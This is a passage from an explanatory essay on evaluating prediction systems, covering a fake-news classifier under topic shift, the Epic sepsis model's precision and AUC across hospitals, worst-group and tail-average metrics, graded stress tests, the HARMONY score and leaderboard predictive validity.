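| Random | 46.1% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.6% | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Topic | 11.9% | 70.1% | 95.0% | 5.5% | 0.807 | 0.943 |
| Time | 11.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.977 | 0.991 |

For the last column, Verma randomly removed real articles from the test set until 46% of the articles were fake, as in the random split, and averaged the results over 20 such samples. This raised F1 in the topic split from 0.807 to 0.943. Verma therefore attributes most of the original fall to the changed share of fake articles and a decision threshold that no longer suited it, and the rest to the classifier becoming worse at telling fake articles from real ones.

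But that division depends on which change comes first. If the share had changed while the classifier kept its old recall and false-positive rate, precision would have been about 96% and F1 about 0.97. The time split is close to this case, with equally rare fakes and a precision of 96.7%. Either rarer fakes or more false alarms alone would have lowered the scores only a little. Together they lowered them a lot, because the false-positive rate rose more than ninefold in a test where real articles outnumbered fake ones by seven to one.

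Verma's other evidence for a real loss is average precision, which fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 in the topic split. But average precision also falls when positives become rarer, because it is calculated from precision values, though Verma treats it as unaffected by the changed share. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Verma also reports, is a better check. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so it doesn't depend on the share of each. AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.987, which confirms that the classifier became somewhat worse at telling fake articles from real ones. Even at this high AUC, 30% of the articles that the classifier flagged were real.

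DistilBERT, a more powerful neural network already trained on a large amount of other text, did worse on the topic split. Its F1 fell from 0.999 on the random split to 0.26 on the topic split, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles. It had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles with the training labels, so the usual check before release would not have revealed the problem. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 on the new topics to 0.80, but finding that threshold requires labelled articles on those topics.

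Verma also ran the classifiers on LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 political statements rated by fact-checkers. The classifiers' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure. Still, the results show little sign that the classifiers had learned to tell true claims from false ones.

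### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and it is involved in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. (Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".)

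Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of positive cases, so a hospital couldn't tell from it how many of its alerts would be correct.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, 6.6% of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, recall was 33% and the false-positive rate was 17%, which gives

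precision = 0.066 × 0.33 / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) ≈ 12%

This matches the precision the researchers measured. Staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. On a test set with equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 66%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 95% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. That is only slightly higher than the 93.4% of all patients who didn't have it, so the lack of an alert offers little reassurance.

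Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's objection that the researchers had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it could only lower the recall, which was already 33%, and would not change the AUC.

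Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had cited the same result as a weakness, since 183 is only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in about 6,900 stays (18% of the total), or roughly 38 stays for each of those patients. Whether that is too many depends on how much work each alert causes, which neither precision nor recall measures.

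### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients.

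University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned to recognize the tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis.

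The AUC also varied between hospitals. In a nine-hospital study included in Patel and colleagues' review, it was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, but 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* quotes the researchers' suggestion that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may be rarer. Rarer sepsis lowers precision, according to the formula, but better discrimination raises it, so a hospital can't tell which effect is larger without testing the model on its own patients.

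### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when it developed the first version. Hospitals can also tune the new version on their own records.

Wong also led an independent test of this version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study used 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model. The researchers set the threshold separately for each system so that recall was 60%.

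| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four. At the same recall, the old version's precision was between 7% and 14%. The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores calculated after the first order for antibiotics or related tests.

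MetroHealth has the best AUC and a third of Oregon's false-positive rate, but its precision is lower because sepsis is much rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Someone who ranked the four by precision would conclude that the model works better in Oregon, although it separates patients with and without sepsis better at MetroHealth.

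The 60% recall leaves out some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases in time.

In their review, Patel and colleagues pooled 11 sets of results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic responded that the review mostly covers first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The objection is fair for the new version, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

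### What counts as one case

Precision also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version both ways, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Precision was 14.5% and the AUC was 0.86.

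The researchers then checked whether each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. Precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one, and the AUC fell to 0.62. Positives are much rarer in this hourly count because few hours are followed by sepsis that soon. The count also includes false alarms that the first method discards, such as an alert two days before a patient develops sepsis.

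The AUC of 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for single predictions with a 12-hour window, using tuned versions of the model, but precision was just as poor, at 3% to 5%. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably use the count per stay, while nurses who receive every alert will see results closer to the hourly figure.

Sepsis is rarer still among children in emergency departments. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's separate model for children on 166,943 visits, only 189 of which involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of the cases with a precision of 3%, which works out to alerts for only about 1.3% of the children without sepsis, far below the 17% for adults in the 2021 test. The article nonetheless presents the low precision as a sign of a very high false alarm rate.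 If sepsis were as common among these children as it was among those adults, about two-thirds of the alerts would be correct, though the model would still miss 64% of the cases.

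## Reporting more than one average: what it reveals and what it costs

Recall and the false-positive rate together are more useful to a hospital than precision alone. Researchers have proposed several other figures to report alongside an average. Each can expose failures that the average hides, but most require more data, and together they may not show which system is best.

### Worst-group accuracy

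Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a system's subgroup results. If eₖ is the error rate in group k, then

worst-group accuracy = 1 − (largest eₖ)

The usual reference for worst-group error is Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They note that the worst group's error is the highest average error that any mix of the groups could produce, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The worst group's accuracy therefore gives a buyer who doesn't know the future mix of users a lower limit on average accuracy, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same.

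They tested the measure on three collections in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. For Waterbirds, they combined photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, so that most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, networks must recognize blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training faces are blond men. In MultiNLI, networks must determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions often contain words like "never".

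Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with a method that concentrates on the group that currently has the highest error. The table gives test accuracy for both methods, with training stopped early in each case.

| Collection | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
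|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Two networks trained on Waterbirds have almost the same average score, but their worst-group scores differ by 79 points. Choosing networks by average score would have favoured ordinary training on all three datasets.

The gap on Waterbirds was smaller when the researchers let ordinary training run to the end, with accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% for the worst group. But worst-group training then lost much of its advantage, and on CelebA it made no difference, because once a network gets every training example right, no group in the training data is left to improve.

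*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in two newer models that answer questions about pictures. As researchers added more pictures with misleading cues to the models' further training, accuracy rose on new pictures of that kind and fell on ordinary ones.

### The cost of measuring small groups

If a group has 50 independent examples and the system gets 90% of them right, the 95% margin of error is 8.3 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,460 examples. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random sample would need about 346,000 people to include that many from the group. Recruiting members of the group deliberately is far cheaper, but someone must first think of testing that group.

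The lowest of several group scores tends to understate that group's true accuracy. Suppose a system is exactly 90% accurate for each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test examples. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81.5%. A reader could mistake this for evidence that the system is less accurate for that group.

A perfect result on a small group is also weak evidence that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so failure rates up to that level remain plausible. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of about 6%, and about 3,000 are needed to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

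These limits affected *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of training methods for medical prediction. No method consistently beat ordinary training for the worst-off group of patients. But the groups were small and the predicted events rare, so the estimates were imprecise and the study may have missed real differences. According to the paper, the best achievable score can also differ between groups. A low score may mean that a group's cases are hard for any system, which more training wouldn't fix.

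### Averaging the worst few per cent

A tail average doesn't require group labels. Evaluators sort the results from worst to best and average only the worst share τ:

tail average = mean of the τN largest losses

N is the number of cases, and τN is rounded up to a whole number. Financial analysts call this conditional value at risk. It equals the ordinary mean when τ is 1 and approaches the single worst case as τ shrinks, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains.

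Suppose two recognizers each average a 10% word error rate over 100 recordings of equal length. One has an error rate of 10% on every recording, while the other has 2% on 90 recordings and 82% on the remaining ten. With τ at 10%, their tail averages are 10% and 82%.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies the idea to programs that must keep the cost of their actions within a budget. In its example, the mean cost of 100 runs is 10, but the ten costliest runs average 100. The paper evaluates tail cost together with task performance, because a program could avoid all costs by doing nothing.

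Tail averages add little when each answer is either right or wrong. If a classifier gets 5% of its answers wrong, the worst 10% contains all the errors and an equal number of correct answers, so the tail average is a 50% error rate. This tail average is always ten times the overall error rate until the overall rate reaches 10%. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the same effect for scores that mostly reach their maximum.

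A tail average also depends on few cases. *READY or Not* (2026), about approving AI agents for use in companies, notes that an average over the worst 1% depends mainly on that 1% of the sample. With 1,000 recordings, that 1% is ten recordings, so a few faulty reference transcripts could dominate the result. The paper recommends fixing the size of the tail before anyone sees the results. *Tail-Influence Sampling* reduces the number of queries needed by collecting more data on the steps that most affect the tail. On simple simulated problems, it needed two to four times fewer queries than complete runs. But its short pilot run can miss a rare, serious outcome, and the method then collects too little data on it.

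The worst cases may have nothing in common except bad luck, which makes them hard to act on. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) addresses this by estimating the expected error for each type of person, defined by features such as age and race, and then averaging those estimates over the worst share of the population. This gives the highest average error of any subgroup of at least a chosen size, including subgroups defined by combinations of features that nobody listed in advance. In data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up 5% of patients. A low error with the share set to 5% would therefore mean a low average error for that group and for every other group at least as large that the chosen features can define.

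### Graded stress tests

In a graded stress test, researchers change one condition in steps and report the score at each step, as Aurora-2 does with noise. The results show where performance starts to fall and how fast.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simulated example with a misleading cue. A classifier is given the shape and colour of each item. Shape determines the right answer in both training and testing, but colour agrees with that answer with probability p in training and 1 − p in the shifted test. At p = 0.5, colour is useless. As p rises to 0.98, the classifier relies more on colour, so its training accuracy climbs towards 99% while its shifted-test accuracy falls to 14%.

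A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. The classifier that fails would have scored higher than it on an ordinary test set with the same colour pattern as the training data.

Graded tests exist for images too. *Spawrious* uses generated images in which certain categories appear with certain backgrounds, and it has easy, medium and hard versions. A test with only one level can reveal a weakness but not the level of difficulty at which it begins. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), for example, added a transparent watermark to ImageNet's validation photographs because networks had learned to associate watermarks with cardboard boxes. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The result doesn't show how faint the watermark would have to be before the networks ignored it.

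Once researchers publish a stress test, it becomes another fixed test set. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses Waterbirds and CelebA, and reports gains of 38.9 and 49.5 points over ordinary training. Researchers have worked on these datasets for years, so such gains may partly reflect methods that suit those collections. Networks trained on one kind of image noise have failed on another that looked much the same, so only a new test could show how far the gains carry over.

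### Do the stress tests agree?

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked whether tests with misleading cues rank training methods similarly. In published results for 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image collection. Across all 22 methods, worst-group accuracies on the two collections were negatively correlated.

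To find out why, they measured how much of each test's difficulty comes from the misleading cue. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, and compared how well the two predict the right answers for the worst group:

K = log (probability under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network)

A high K means that discouraging a model from using the cue helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The cue is therefore not the main difficulty in NICO++, and there is little reason to expect a method designed to overcome such cues to do well there.

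Bell and colleagues propose three checks for a test. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, the test should separate good methods from bad ones, and it should agree most with tests that have a similar K. ImageNetBG, a test with altered backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI, one of the collections that Sagawa and colleagues used, failed the third. That check is rough because it compares each test with at most ten others. Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the test whose K is closest to their own data's, rather than by its average over all the tests.

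*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialized methods across seven collections of shifted data. One explanation is that the specialized methods don't work. Another, from the Stanford study *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that most such collections contain no shift that lowers the accuracy of models that rely on a misleading cue. The study derives the conditions under which a shift would do so, and shows that accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data, disappears when those conditions hold.

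Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays by the chest tubes that many of the patients had already received as treatment. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated. Testing the network on X-rays from a new hospital won't reveal the problem if tubes are just as common there, because it will still score well.

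The Stanford researchers recommend tests on which accuracy on the line fails. These tests are suitable for checking whether a method resists misleading cues. But because they are selected for this property, researchers can't use them to estimate how often harmful shifts occur in practice.

### HARMONY

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measure how well a benchmark's average represents its parts. Questions rarely come with suitable subject labels, so a program groups those for which a language model predicts similar answers. Let wᵢ be the share of questions in part i, aᵢ the model's accuracy on them and μ its overall accuracy. The score, called HARMONY, takes three steps:

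closeness to the average: cᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

weight of the part: pᵢ = wᵢcᵢ / Σ wⱼcⱼ

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here k is the number of parts, and b reflects the typical spread of the accuracies but is at least 2 percentage points. HARMONY is 1 if all parts have equal weight and close to 0 if one part has nearly all the weight.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families, and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA. The average on the low-HARMONY benchmarks had depended heavily on which kinds of question were common.

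HARMONY doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between parts, because b grows with the spread. Four equally large parts with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% give a HARMONY of 0.93, and so do accuracies of 78%, 76%, 74% and 72%. HARMONY can also be low when a model is equally accurate on every part, so the average represents each one perfectly. If one of four such parts contains 85% of the questions and the others 5% each, HARMONY is only 0.42.

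A model can have a high HARMONY value and still perform poorly. On a set of college biology questions, the smallest of five Qwen3 models had the highest HARMONY, 0.95, and the lowest accuracy, 47.2%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY alongside accuracy and regard it as a complement to the results for each part of a test set.

Scores broken down by subject can be very noisy. On college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-4B overall, by 69.6% to 58.8%, but the smaller model led in electromagnetism by 83.3% to 66.7% and in special relativity by 71.4% to 57.1%. The percentages correspond to 6 questions on electromagnetism and 14 on relativity, so the smaller model led by one answer in the first and two in the second.

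### Judging a ranking by its predictions

HARMONY compares an average with results from the same benchmark. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging a ranking by its predictive validity, meaning how well it predicts the ranking on new data. They work mostly at IBM and Columbia University on AI agents for industrial maintenance. The measure is a rank correlation, which without ties is

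ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and dᵢ is the difference between system i's two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

Their main evidence is a competition with 149 teams that had public and hidden tests. For planning tasks, the correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 across only 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The interval is so wide that the public ranking could be moderately useful or misleading. Even the public planning ranking was coarse, because the 20 teams had only eight different scores.

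Patel and colleagues want to test rankings on held-out tasks, on reworded requests, and on a different type of equipment, such as pumps when the agents were ranked on chillers. They have not yet run the experiment, but they will consider their concern unfounded if the correlation reaches 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that many rankings could be predicted accurately. Across eight agent benchmarks, predicted and actual rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Predictions of scores were much worse, with R² falling from 0.90 to 0.65 when the software around the model changed. However, these predictions were for existing benchmarks, which are probably an easier test than new equipment or a competition's hidden tasks.

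A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't show which system to buy. Patel and colleagues therefore also suggest scoring each system by taking its average and subtracting penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results. They have not settled the weights, but any choice will again produce a single number in which a high average can offset instability.

### The case for a single number

A single number makes systems easy to compare, which helped both newcomers and funders under the common task method. With several scores, there may be no clear winner. If five scores were unrelated, one of two systems would lead on all five only one time in 16. Real scores usually rise and fall together, so one system leads on all five more often than this, but close competitors will often each lead on at least one score.

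More scores also give developers more chances to pick a flattering one. Suppose a new system is no better than the old one in any of 20 separate groups, and a test in each group has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement. The chance of at least one such finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If everyone agrees beforehand to judge by one score, the chance stays at 5%.

Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that testing for predictive validity is more expensive than computing an average, so it could leave evaluation to well-funded institutions. They suggest that researchers share the reworded tasks and checking programs.

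Agreeing on the score in advance protects against selective reporting, and Aurora-2 showed that this is possible with a full table too. A single score offers little protection if developers choose it themselves or choose how to average it, as they can with PSNR.
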